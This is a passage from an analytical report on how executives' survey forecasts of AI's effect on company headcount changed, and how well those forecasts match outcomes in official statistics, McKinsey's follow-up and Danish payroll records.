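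| 40 companies that answered only the second time | | −2.0% |
| Average | −0.8% | −1.4% |

The average falls by 0.6 points, but the average among companies that stayed in the sample falls by only 0.2. These companies make up 60% of the sample, so they contribute 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12 points, a fifth of the total change. The other −0.48 points come from replacing 40 companies with ones whose executives were more pessimistic. A repeated cross-section would produce the same two averages but could not show that most executives' expectations had barely changed.

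Enough companies answered both rounds of the British panel to test whether the same companies changed their answers. The two rounds cover 2,793 different companies, about 1,900 of which answered in the winter, so roughly 900 answered only in the spring. If the spring round was as big as the winter one, about 1,000 companies answered both times. Yotzov and colleagues compare the two rounds' averages but not the answers of those 1,000 companies. The panel recruits steadily, so its membership probably didn't change much over nine months. This suggests that most of the drop in the average reflects changed answers.

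Even when a company stays in the survey, the person answering for it can change. If a new finance director is less hopeful about AI than the last one, the data will look as if the company revised its forecast.

Some executives had good reason to revise their expectations, because they were learning what AI tools could do. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British respondents who didn't use AI at work fell from 45% to 25%, and average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The share of companies using AI rose from 61% to 71%.

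Executives who became gloomier were mostly forecasting job losses they had not yet seen in their own companies. In the winter, 89% of British companies said AI had not affected their headcount over the past three years. American businesses gave similar answers to the US Census Bureau, which has twice asked how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) shows that in the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the shares were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, even though far more businesses were using AI.

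### The moving three-year window

"The next three years" ended in early 2028 for an executive who answered in spring 2025, and at the end of 2028 for one who answered that winter. If AI's effect grows each year, the later period includes more of it, so an executive whose beliefs haven't changed will predict a larger effect.

Suppose that an executive in spring 2025 expected AI to remove 0.09% of the company's jobs in the first year, 0.27% in the second, 0.44% in the third and 0.62% in the fourth. Asked about the next three years, the executive would answer 0.80%. Nine months later, the three-year window would exclude three-quarters of the first year (0.07 points) and include three-quarters of the fourth (0.47 points), so the same executive would answer 1.20% without any change of opinion. The 0.40-point difference is two-thirds of the fall in the British panel.

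The result depends on the assumption that losses speed up. An executive who expected the same loss every year would give the same answer in both rounds, so the moving window could explain anything from none of the British fall to most of it. It explains less of the next change, because by July 2026 the executive in the example would have answered about 1.5%, while the international average moved towards zero. Unless the new countries account for all of that move, something else was reducing the losses executives expected.

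Pollsters could avoid the problem by asking about a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, in every round. The time left would shrink with each round, which creates another difficulty, but if CEOs in a later round expected bigger job losses by the same date, that would be clear evidence that the forecast had changed.

### Payroll taxes and a bad November

British companies also had another reason to consider employing fewer people that winter, because the government had raised employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, in April 2025. The Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) reports that employment growth weakened sharply at firms that cut staff in response. Employment at firms that had not cut staff because of the tax kept growing, at about 2.1% in the three months to November, according to the panel's own summary.

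The mood worsened in the weeks before the government's autumn Budget, when a Bank of England survey showed private-sector employment falling at its fastest monthly rate since July 2021. In GB News' *Bank of England issues urgent economy warning*, the economist Rob Wood blamed "chaotic pre-Budget tax hike speculation". The winter round of AI questions began that month.

These conditions could have affected the AI answers in two ways. An executive who already planned to employ fewer people because of the tax might have attributed some of the reduction to AI. Or the tax might have made AI a better investment, since replacing a job now saves more money. In the second case the gloomier forecast is sound, because AI would remove more jobs than it would have without the tax.

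The panel's data suggest that a weak economy accounts for less than half of the fall. Other things being equal, a company whose past and expected employment growth were both two points lower than another's expected an AI effect only about 0.14 points more negative, which is about a quarter of the 0.6-point fall. But this compares companies at the same time, so it can't pick up any effect a national scare may have had on all of them.

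A better check would be to split the panel into companies that cut staff because of the tax and companies that didn't. If both groups lowered their AI forecasts by the same amount, the tax would be a poor explanation for the drop.

### British finance chiefs in autumn 2026

A later British survey, conducted by Deloitte between 17 September and 1 October 2026, found that 52% of CFOs expected AI to cut headcount within a year. Conditions had changed since the previous winter. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November reports that the economy had been stronger than expected since July and the labour market was showing signs of stabilising, although energy prices were rising. A slump in hiring is therefore a weaker explanation for the autumn's answers, but high employment costs, which The Straits Times mentions, remain a plausible one.

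Deloitte surveyed only 66 CFOs, 12 from the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies listed in London and 25 from the FTSE 250, the next tier. The 52 percent figure represents 34 people, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The Straits Times gives no earlier result for the same question, so the figure doesn't show whether expectations changed. If an earlier round had surveyed a new sample of the same size, its result would have to differ by about 17 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

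Two-thirds of the CFOs surveyed said they had achieved just a quarter of the change they ultimately expected from AI, so they were mostly describing plans. Only a third, about 22 people, thought AI would help to raise profit margins over the next year, so at least 12 of the 34 (52%) who expected cuts did not expect better margins from AI. Some may have thought the cost of the tools would use up the savings.

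### Fewer junior jobs

The clearest shift in the repeated polls was in junior roles. In the Oliver Wyman Forum's survey, 43% of CEOs were reducing them, two and a half times the share a year earlier, although weak sales or a wish for more experienced staff could explain part of the rise. A growing share of these CEOs were also holding headcount flat, which a company can do while reducing junior roles, for example by replacing three trainees who leave with three mid-career recruits.

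Accenture asked British leaders specifically about AI's effect on demand for entry-level roles. Almost 40% expected AI to reduce demand, up from about a fifth two years earlier, while the share expecting it to increase demand fell from 40% to 15%. The group in between grew only slightly. On this question, opinion moved towards lower demand rather than towards both extremes, though the two polls can't show how much of the move happened after the start of 2025.

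### Gloomier, more hopeful or further apart

There is fairly strong evidence that British leaders became gloomier in 2025. The panel asked the same question each time and verified its respondents, and the fall is too large to be sampling error. A moving window and a poor economy could explain a good part of the fall, but they could explain all of it only if both effects were close to their largest plausible size. For 2026, KPMG's rise from 35% to 53%, McKinsey's rise from 32% to 39% and the two polls on junior roles also suggest that leaders became gloomier.

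EY's fall from 46% to 24%, if the question stayed the same, and the summer survey both suggest that CEOs became more hopeful. The summer survey is better evidence because its question covers the net effect and its results show higher expected productivity alongside steady headcount. However, the survey added countries, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Both readings can be true for 2026 because KPMG and Oliver Wyman Forum asked about parts of a company, while the summer survey asked about the whole company. More leaders may have expected to cut particular teams or junior jobs but win enough new business to keep total headcount the same.

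The evidence that opinion split into two camps is weaker. The summer survey found many executives on each side, but not many more than the winter survey had, and it included three countries that the winter survey left out.

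## What it means to say a job cut is because of AI

Many of the polls that showed leaders becoming gloomier or more hopeful asked how AI would change headcount, which is harder to answer than whether a company will grow or shrink. An executive has to compare the company with a version of itself that never bought AI, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe that version, so every survey answer about AI's effect includes a guess about what would have happened without AI.

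### One company, three honest answers

Suppose an office-supplies wholesaler starts the year with 1,000 employees. Fifty leave through normal turnover, nobody is laid off, and the company hires only 20 people, so it ends the year with 970. During the year, sales fall by 2% because customers are spending less, and a new AI system that reads and enters orders raises output per worker by 1%. The percentage change in headcount is roughly the change in output minus the change in output per worker, or −2 − 1 = −3%. This matches the 30 unfilled jobs, all of which are in order processing.

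Three managers at the wholesaler receive a survey that asks how AI affected headcount over the year.

| Respondent | Headcount without AI, in their view | AI-attributed effect | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of order processing | 1,000 | −30 | AI cut jobs |
| Human resources director | 980 | −10 | The company hired less because of AI |
| Finance director | 970 | 0 | No effect |

The head of order processing remembers that in earlier slumps the company kept the team at full strength and waited for sales to recover. This time it didn't, because the software could enter the orders. The human resources director thinks weak sales alone would have left 20 posts empty and AI accounts for the other ten. The finance director, who had capped headcount at 970 before anyone ordered the software, thinks AI influenced which posts stayed empty but not how many.

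All three know the same facts, and the payroll records can't show who is right, because they list 970 employees either way. In the four-country survey, the first two managers would choose "a decrease of less than 5%" and the finance director would choose "no effect".

Two causes can each explain an entire job cut. Suppose that with weak sales and no AI, the wholesaler would have kept everyone and waited, and that with AI and strong sales, it would have used the time saved to take more orders. Without AI or with strong sales, all 30 posts would have been filled, so AI explains the whole reduction and so does weak demand. Respondents asked to divide 100% among the causes would have to invent a split.

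### Cuts with no replacement

Companies also describe job cuts as "because of AI" when no software has taken over the work. The Irish Times (2026) cites Meta, which cut about 1,000 jobs from its metaverse division in January 2026 while moving money towards AI devices. Meta might have kept those jobs if it had not wanted to spend more on AI, but that doesn't mean AI could do them.

Other companies cut staff in the hope that AI will do the work later. The research firm Forrester counts these layoffs as "AI-washing", along with layoffs that companies make for other reasons and blame on AI (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February that both AI-washing and real displacement by AI were happening, and that he didn't know the exact percentage (Fortune, 2026).

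The Australian airline Qantas shows how hard it can be to separate job cuts caused by AI from those caused by offshoring. It is cutting 850 jobs and moving some office work overseas in what it presents as an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs." Deciding who is right requires knowing how many of the 850 jobs would have moved abroad without any new software. Qantas could estimate that number well, but it also has the most reason to prefer one answer.

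### Surveys that ask companies for their reasons

Surveys can avoid the counterfactual by asking companies that have already changed their headcount why they did so. In 2025, Chief Executive asked this about frontline staff and allowed more than one reason. Among companies that had reduced frontline headcount, 59% cited a change in revenue, 52% cost-cutting and 31% AI.

The article's headline presents the 31% as a third of all companies, but only 21.3% of companies had reduced their frontline staff. If the 31% applies to that group, as the other percentages do, about 6.6% of all companies had cut frontline jobs at least partly because of AI. Some companies may have cut other kinds of jobs. Chief Executive doesn't give the number of respondents, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

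The three shares add up to 142%, so many companies gave more than one reason. The published figures don't show how often AI was the only reason. It could have been the only one at every company that named it, or at none of them. Revenue clearly mattered. Among companies whose revenue fell by up to 5%, 43% reduced frontline staff, compared with a quarter of those growing by up to 5% and 12% of those growing by 5% to 10%.

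Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off employees find new work, counts the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In the same months of 2025 they blamed it for about 55,000, or just under 5%.

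AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled, while the number of cuts attributed to AI grew 2.6 times, because total cuts fell. More than half of that fall came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92%. If employers had announced as many total cuts in 2026 as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%.

The wholesaler would not appear in these figures because it announced nothing. That matters because British executives expected most of AI's effect on jobs to come through reduced hiring.

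### The S&P Global survey and the 83%

De Lima, Johnston and Malin, of the financial data company S&P Global, used a special edition of its Purchasing Managers' Index, a regular survey of companies' orders, output and staffing. They subtracted the share of companies that reported losing jobs because of AI from the share that reported gaining them. The difference was −5 percentage points worldwide for the past 12 months, and −2 for companies' forecasts of the next 12.

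| | Past 12 months | Next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | −5 | −2 |
| Large companies | −8 | −13 |
| Medium-sized companies | | +2 |
| Small companies | | +3 |

The table gives the figures by size that De Lima and colleagues report in their text. A balance of −5 could mean that 6% of companies lost jobs and 1% gained them, or that 25% lost them and 20% gained them. The balance also doesn't show how many jobs were lost or gained. The results varied by country, from −6 in Britain and −2 in Germany to +9 in Italy.

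In a separate survey of what organisations wanted from AI, 64% named more efficient processes, 59% employee productivity and only 24% headcount reduction. These aims can differ from the effects. The wholesaler bought its software to enter orders faster, but ended up with fewer people in order processing.

De Lima and colleagues also report that 994 companies (83%) in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, had a lower headcount in January 2026 than a year before, while 153 (13%) had a higher one. The remaining 53 presumably had no change or no data.

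A bigger problem is that the article doesn't give a source for its counts. Most listed companies publish their headcount once a year, at the end of their financial year, so few would have reported a figure for January. If the counts came from a database of online career profiles, the latest month could look too low because people who had recently changed jobs hadn't updated their profiles. The 83% also includes companies that shrank by ten people and companies that sold a division whose staff just changed employers.

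De Lima and colleagues use the 83% figure to argue that AI can't be the only reason for recent reductions. They are very likely right, and the Chief Executive results support this on their own. The 83% contains no information about what caused the reductions, and until S&P Global publishes its method, it is too uncertain to show how widespread they were.

### Why companies might overstate AI's role

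Economists at the consultancy Oxford Economics suspect that some companies use AI to make layoffs look like good news. In a January 2026 report, described by Fortune (2026), they argue that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to, for example, past over-hiring. They base this on economy-wide data that, in their view, don't show companies replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Those data don't show why any particular company blamed AI. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, told The Irish Times that many cuts were meant to "impress" investors.

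Employers do not always seem to consider AI the better explanation to give for job cuts. In the first 11 months of 2025, they blamed market and economic conditions for about 245,000 announced cuts, more than four times as many as they blamed on AI, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

Resume.org, a résumé website, surveyed 1,000 managers, and 59% said they presented layoffs as AI-driven because investors would take that better than economic pressure or over-hiring. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced workers. The Biggish reports the 59% as a share of firms, but the respondents were individual managers, many of whom may never have written a layoff announcement.

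Some chief executives may tie layoffs to AI as a way to push the remaining employees to adopt the technology, as Brady (2026) describes in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*.

Survey firms that sell advice on AI may have a motive too. CIO's *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense* (2026) reports that 80% of large enterprises told the research company Gartner that they had reduced their workforce after launching automation projects. That figure includes cuts that the projects didn't cause, so the wholesaler would count towards the 80% even if its finance director was right. But Gartner also found no correlation between layoffs and the return on the projects, which doesn't help sell AI as a way to replace staff.

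A consulting firm gains when clients believe that AI works, but not necessarily when they believe that it destroys jobs, so commercial interest could push the figures it publishes up or down.

### Mark Ma's research on managers and layoffs

Mark Ma, who teaches business at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues tested whether investors reward companies for AI-related layoffs. They combined millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor with thousands of corporate financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma reports that the average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero. More than half of the reactions were negative or near zero, although shares of the financial technology company Block jumped.

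This weakens the idea that companies benefit from blaming AI for job cuts, but managers may still expect them to. Ma thinks managers feel pressure to show a return on AI spending and that cutting labour costs is a quick way to do it. Some companies in the study laid people off to free up money before they invested in AI.

Ma and his colleagues also found that announcements of AI-related job cuts became more common as announcements of AI investment did. Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence and sees it as evidence of a deliberate strategy. But both kinds of announcement would probably have become more common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, even if the companies announcing cuts weren't the ones announcing investment. The researchers also had only company announcements to go on, so they can't tell whether AI caused the cuts or was just the reason companies gave.

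Ma said in the Miami Herald interview *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that the research covers more than 3,200 firms. Managers were very optimistic about AI, but their optimism did not really correlate with their companies' productivity. Employees were much more negative about AI than about their employers in general, and their feelings about AI did help explain productivity. Ma concludes that layoffs and fear of losing jobs are cancelling out the gains that managers expect.

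His data would also fit causation in the opposite direction. People at a badly run company may be unhappy about everything, including its AI tools, so their complaints about AI may partly be complaints about management. HR Dive reports on a separate analysis of more than 500,000 Glassdoor reviews, in which employees who wrote negatively about AI rated senior leaders 2.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 from those who wrote positively. That gap was wider than the ones for pay and work-life balance.

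Another weakness of the result for managers is that the researchers' sources include earnings calls, where executives' optimism is partly a performance for investors. If nearly every manager sounds optimistic, there is also little variation in optimism to compare with productivity.

The finding still matters for attribution, because a manager who sincerely overrates AI will blame it for unfilled jobs that weak sales would have caused anyway. Executives who attribute job cuts to AI are often relying on productivity gains that haven't arrived. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that about 95% of the discussion of AI and productivity on earnings calls concerned future gains, compared with about 75% for other productivity talk, as CIO Dive reports.

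### Why companies might play it down

In a November article in Fortune, Colvin (2025) wrote that big companies were changing what was acceptable, and even virtuous, to say publicly about replacing people with AI. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that year that its support staff had shrunk from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads."

By the following August, executives had become more careful in how they talked about AI and layoffs, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026). Etsy's chief executive said 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", and Microsoft's head of personnel said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated. Both added that AI was changing how people worked. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company chose this framing deliberately.

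Public opinion gave them a reason. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 American adults that month, 61% thought AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21% thought it would mean more. Mercer found that the share of employees concerned about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%, according to Quartz.

This caution may have affected what companies announced. In the Challenger figures, employers blamed AI for nearly 113,000 cuts through the end of July, about 24% of the total. From August through October they blamed it for roughly 8,400, about 6% of the cuts in those months, calculated by subtracting the July and November figures from the year's AI total. In November they blamed it for 20,992, or 28%.

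The drop in job cuts attributed to AI in August and the rise by November don't reflect changes in what AI could do. Different companies were cutting, and some may have described their cuts differently. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, as well as technology companies. The counts record only the reason an employer gives, so they can't separate a change in which companies are cutting from a change in wording.

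KPMG conducted its autumn survey during the same cautious weeks, and the share of CEOs planning reductions in some areas rose to 53%. If the public mood made CEOs more reluctant to admit to cuts, the true rise was larger than the published one.

Private conversations might be franker than press releases. Axios spoke to 20 chief executives, and all of them were reducing future hiring partly because of generative AI, according to Raw Story's *‘What if they’re right?’ CEOs sound alarm on jobs crisis*. However, it is easy to agree that AI is "partly" the reason, and the 20 executives Axios chose to interview aren't a representative sample.

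Comparing private surveys with public announcements can also mislead. *NBER*, an Interview Query blog post, claims in its headline that finance chiefs plan nine times more AI layoffs in 2026. That number apparently comes from dividing Baslandze and colleagues' estimate of 502,000 jobs by the 55,000 cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025. But the 502,000 is a net effect on employment that includes people companies never hire, while the 55,000 counts announced cuts. The ratio would be well above one even if every company were honest.

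### What confidentiality can and can't fix

An executive answering a central bank's survey has no investors to impress or staff to reassure, because the bank publishes only totals. This should make the answers more reliable than public statements, and there is some evidence that it does. In winter 2025–26, when Colvin thought boasting about AI had become acceptable, few executives in the four-country survey seem to have done so in their answers. More than 90% said that AI had not affected their headcount. Almost as many reported no effect on productivity (Tangermann, 2026, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*).

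The comparison is not entirely fair, because the companies that boast are mostly large and listed, while many in the central banks' panels have no outside shareholders to impress. The banks also know who their panel members are, so an executive worried about political attention may hesitate to mention planned cuts.

Confidentiality also removes a reason to be careful, because nobody will investigate a wrong answer on a survey form. David Shargel, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell (2026), warns that companies can face serious consequences if regulators think they have misled investors about AI's role in layoffs.

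Above all, confidentiality doesn't prevent sincere mistakes. Finance chiefs in the CFO Survey credited AI with far more productivity than their other answers implied, and British executives in hotels and restaurants may have blamed it for headcount reductions that had other causes. The British executives had little to gain from doing so, because only the Bank of England would see their answers.

Researchers could measure how much executives hold back by using a list experiment, a standard method for sensitive subjects. Half of a panel would get four possible reasons for employing fewer people, such as weak sales, higher wage costs, outsourcing and a lack of suitable applicants, and the other half would get the same four plus AI. Executives would report only how many reasons applied to their company, so nobody would have to admit to a particular one.

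If the first half reported 1.4 reasons on average and the second half 1.6, AI would be a reason at about 20% of companies. If only 10% said so when asked directly, about half of those companies would be hiding it. The method needs large samples, though. If the British panel's 1,900 companies were split in two and their answers typically varied by about one reason, the margin of error would be around 9 points, so the method would detect only widespread concealment.

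## What happened after the forecasts

Confidential surveys may collect honest forecasts, but they can still be wrong. Most forecasts about AI and headcount covered periods that had not ended by late 2026. The three-year forecasts from 2025, for example, run until 2028. McKinsey, however, asked for one-year forecasts in 2025 and then asked in 2026 what had happened.

### McKinsey's 32% and 14%

In summer 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. The following spring, only 14% said AI had contributed to a reduction over the past year, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Even so, 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead.

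The first survey ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025. The second ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants in 97 countries. Both times, McKinsey asked the headcount question only of people whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function.

| AI's effect on total headcount | Forecast for next year, 2025 | Reported for past year, 2026 | Forecast for next year, 2026 |
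|---|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| of which 3% to 10% | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| of which more than 10% | 12% | 6% | About 13% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Any increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |
| Respondents | 1,753 | 1,521 | 1,521 |

Respondents overestimated increases as well as decreases. 13% had forecast an increase, but only 8% reported one. They misjudged how many organisations would cut jobs more than how deeply those organisations would cut. Of the respondents who forecast a decrease, 63% expected it to be between 3% and 10%, and 57% of those who later reported a decrease put it in that range. In all 11 business functions in the survey, from human resources to manufacturing, fewer respondents reported reductions than had predicted them.

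One possible reason is that AI had helped individuals more than organisations. Eighty percent of the 2026 respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Organisations that can't yet use the time saved to lower their costs have little reason to employ fewer people.

The gap between 32% and 14% is too large to be explained by sampling error, which would rarely shift the difference by more than about 3 points. The samples could still differ in other ways, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who completed both surveys. This is the best evidence that the forecasts were too high. McKinsey did not publish separate figures for this group, or the share of its members who forecast a cut and later reported one, so the 14% could include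 organisations whose respondents had expected no change.

The two periods also don't quite match. Someone who answered in July 2025 was forecasting up to July 2026, but the second survey closed on 8 June. The 14% would therefore miss cuts planned for the last few weeks of the forecast period, and it could include cuts made in May or June 2025, before the first survey. A mismatch of a month or two at either end is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

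Attribution is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manager who expected AI to shrink the company might have seen it shrink but blamed weak sales. The manager would then have been right about the company's size and changed their mind only about the cause.

Because companies differ in size, the share cutting jobs can also fall short of the forecast even as the number of jobs lost exceeds it. Suppose 32 out of 100 companies, each with 1,000 employees, expect to cut 5% of their staff, a total of 1,600 jobs. A year later they have cut nothing, but 14 others, each with 5,000 employees, have cut 5%, a total of 3,500 jobs. The share of companies cutting jobs is less than half the forecast, but the number of jobs lost is more than double. McKinsey weighted its answers by each country's contribution to world output, not employment, so its results don't show whether anything like this happened.

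A decrease also had to be at least 3% to count, more than twice the average decrease that American or British executives in the four-country survey expected over three years. A company that employed 2% fewer people because of AI would fall under "little or no change". The 14% therefore leaves out small reductions, though the forecasts did too.

Of the 1,490 respondents in 2026 who used AI in their own jobs, 44% held top executive posts and another 28% were senior managers or other executives. The rest were middle managers and non-managers, who may know little about hiring plans.

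The share expecting a reduction rose from 32% to 39%, while the share expecting an increase fell 3 points and the share who didn't know fell 4 points. The share expecting no change stayed at 43%. If respondents overpredicted by the same proportion again, about 17% would report a reduction in 2027 (39 × 14/32). This is only a rough estimate, because one year's error doesn't establish a pattern and AI tools had improved a great deal since the first forecast.

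### Executives' record on total headcount

Executives are much better at forecasting their company's total headcount. Once a quarter, the American and British central-bank panels ask their members to predict sales and employment growth over the next 12 months. A year later, the researchers compare each prediction with the growth the company reported. Yotzov and colleagues found that the two match closely, and they treat this as a reason to trust the same executives' forecasts about AI.

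David Altig, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues had already tested the American panel in *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (2022). Its members give five possible outcomes for the coming year, from very bad to very good, and assign each a probability. Companies whose executives expected faster growth grew faster. Executives who gave a wider range of outcomes, and so were less certain, went on to make larger forecast errors.

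*Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, found that finance chiefs were too sure of their stock market forecasts. Over ten years of an earlier form of the CFO Survey, finance chiefs gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. Those whose ranges for the market were too narrow also tended to give ranges that were too narrow for their own companies' projects, and their companies invested and borrowed more.

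This kind of overconfidence doesn't push forecasts in one direction, since an executive can be too sure that AI will cut 5% of jobs or too sure that it will cut none. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2022) found something similar among American managers. Their forecasts of sales growth weren't too optimistic on average, but the managers underestimated how uncertain sales were and overreacted to recent events, expecting too much growth after good news and too little after bad news. If they react to news about AI the same way, their forecasts could swing from round to round by more than the technology justifies.

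A different type of overconfidence would explain forecasts that are too high. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied chief executives who apparently overrated their companies' prospects, judging by how much of their own wealth they kept in company shares. When these companies had plenty of cash, they invested more heavily than others. An executive who overrates an AI project will probably expect too large a gain in output per worker, and may then forecast too many job cuts.

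### Why a good record on totals says little about AI

Every year, executives can compare their forecast of total headcount with the number of people on the payroll and use the error to improve their next forecast. They also control much of the result, because they approve the hiring. They can't check a forecast of AI's effect on headcount the same way, because nobody can observe how many people the company would have employed without AI.

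Errors in the parts can also cancel out:

error in total headcount = error in the AI part + error in everything else

Suppose an executive forecasts 2% headcount growth, with higher sales adding 4% and AI subtracting 2%. Headcount does grow by 2%, but sales add only 2.5% and AI subtracts only 0.5%. The total forecast is exactly right, but the forecast AI effect is four times too large, and the executive would have no way of noticing.

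Nor would a researcher who compared forecast and actual growth across many companies, because most differences in growth have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that growth from other causes typically varies between companies by 10 percentage points and the AI effect by only 2. Assume that executives forecast the first part perfectly and guess the second at random. The correlation between forecast and actual growth, which would be 1 if they matched perfectly, would be:

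10² / (10² + 2²) = 100/104 ≈ 0.96

The forecasts would look excellent even though the executives knew nothing about AI's effect.

The validation also covers one-year forecasts, while the AI question covers three years. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that conditions are changing so fast that extending recent trends can lead to large errors. They argue for asking executives because nobody else knows each company as well. No technology firm or professional forecaster can judge how AI will affect a particular chain of restaurants. This is a good reason to prefer executives' forecasts to other people's, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

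### What official surveys have found

Statistical offices ask businesses about AI's effects so far, and their samples are much larger than those of most executive polls. In the US Census Bureau's latest round, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over six months, and 2.0% said it had decreased it. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for businesses of different sizes, and that weighting them by employment made almost no difference. The information sector, which includes publishing and software, was the only one where fewer than 92% reported no change.

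These percentages almost certainly describe businesses that use AI, not all businesses. In the first round, two years earlier, about 5% of businesses used AI and 5.4% of respondents reported an effect on employment. If that 5.4% were a share of all businesses, every AI user would have had to report an effect.

Answers to questions about tasks show why the effect could be so small. Ten percent of AI users said AI did a task an employee used to do, 11% said it did something nobody had done before, and 44% said it supported work an employee was already doing. Most users (64%) had changed nothing about their business to use AI. Among the few users whose employees' tasks AI had taken over, however, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" of them rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two rounds.

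In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about headcount in a voluntary business survey that it runs every two weeks. In late September 2025, 4% of businesses using AI said it had reduced their headcount, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025). *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports the same share for late December, when 5% of businesses planning to adopt AI expected it to reduce their headcount. Unlike in McKinsey's surveys, the forecast and the reported share were nearly the same, although they came from different businesses.

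By June 2026 the ONS had more detailed figures. Among businesses using AI to improve their operations (the most common use), 6% reported a decrease in headcount, 1% an increase and 63% no change. The remaining 30% or so were unsure or said the question didn't apply to them. Reductions were most common among medium-sized businesses, at just under 7%.

| Survey | Who answered | Period | AI increased headcount | AI decreased headcount |
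|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | People at organisations using AI | Past year | 8% | 14% |
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 to February 2026 | Businesses, apparently those using AI | Past six months | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| ONS, June 2026 | British businesses using AI to improve operations | So far | 1% | 6% |

If different businesses made reductions in each half of the year, the American figure would be about 4% for a full year, still far below McKinsey's 14%. Small businesses dominate the official samples, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. People who choose to answer a consulting firm's survey about AI may also work for organisations that use it more. If the official figures are closer to the truth for most companies, forecasts like the 32% were even further off than McKinsey's results suggest.

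Small British firms reported much the same. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, describes a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 95% of small and medium-sized firms using AI said it had not affected their workforce size over the past year. Most firms (86%) said job roles hadn't changed either.

In October, The Straits Times reported that 52% of British CFOs expected AI to cut headcount within a year, but few British businesses had yet experienced such cuts. The CFOs' companies are much larger than most in the official survey, and AI may affect them differently. However, the ONS found that only 9% of AI-using businesses with 250 or more employees used the technology extensively, so many large companies would have to expand their use of AI quickly for the forecast to come true.

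The official surveys share a weakness with the executive polls, because both rely on a manager to judge what AI did. A manager who hasn't noticed that the company is hiring less will report no change.

### The Danish payroll records

Bonin and two other economists at Denmark's central bank studied AI's effect without relying on managers' judgements. They combined an official survey of companies' use of technology with a monthly register of every wage payment in the country. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, dropped its questions about AI from the survey in 2022, but Statistics Denmark kept asking them, so the economists could identify companies that first used AI in 2023.

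The economists compared those companies with others in the same industry that reported no AI use. The adopters were larger to begin with and had more staff in jobs that AI could affect, so a simple comparison of headcounts would have been misleading. Instead, the study worked in three steps:

1. For each company, they estimated the path its employment was on in 2021 and 2022.
2. They measured how far the company had moved from that path in each later month.
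3. They compared the adopters' departures from their paths with those of the non-adopters.

Adopters had fallen about 6% behind two years after adoption and about 11% behind by late 2025. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent employees (two half-time workers count as one). These smaller adopters were about 15% behind their earlier path, while larger adopters stayed on theirs.

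Suppose a company had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and was growing by 4% a year. At that rate, it would have about 56 employees three years later, and a 15% shortfall would leave it with 48. Its owner would see a drop of two employees, but the shortfall measured in the study would be eight.

Most of those jobs disappeared through reduced hiring, not layoffs. The number of employees with less than two years at the company fell about 24% below trend, and the workforce grew older. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and young university graduates were affected more than others. Wages didn't change. The fastest-growing small adopters grew about as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters, so the gap between adopters and non-adopters came from companies with middling or weaker growth.

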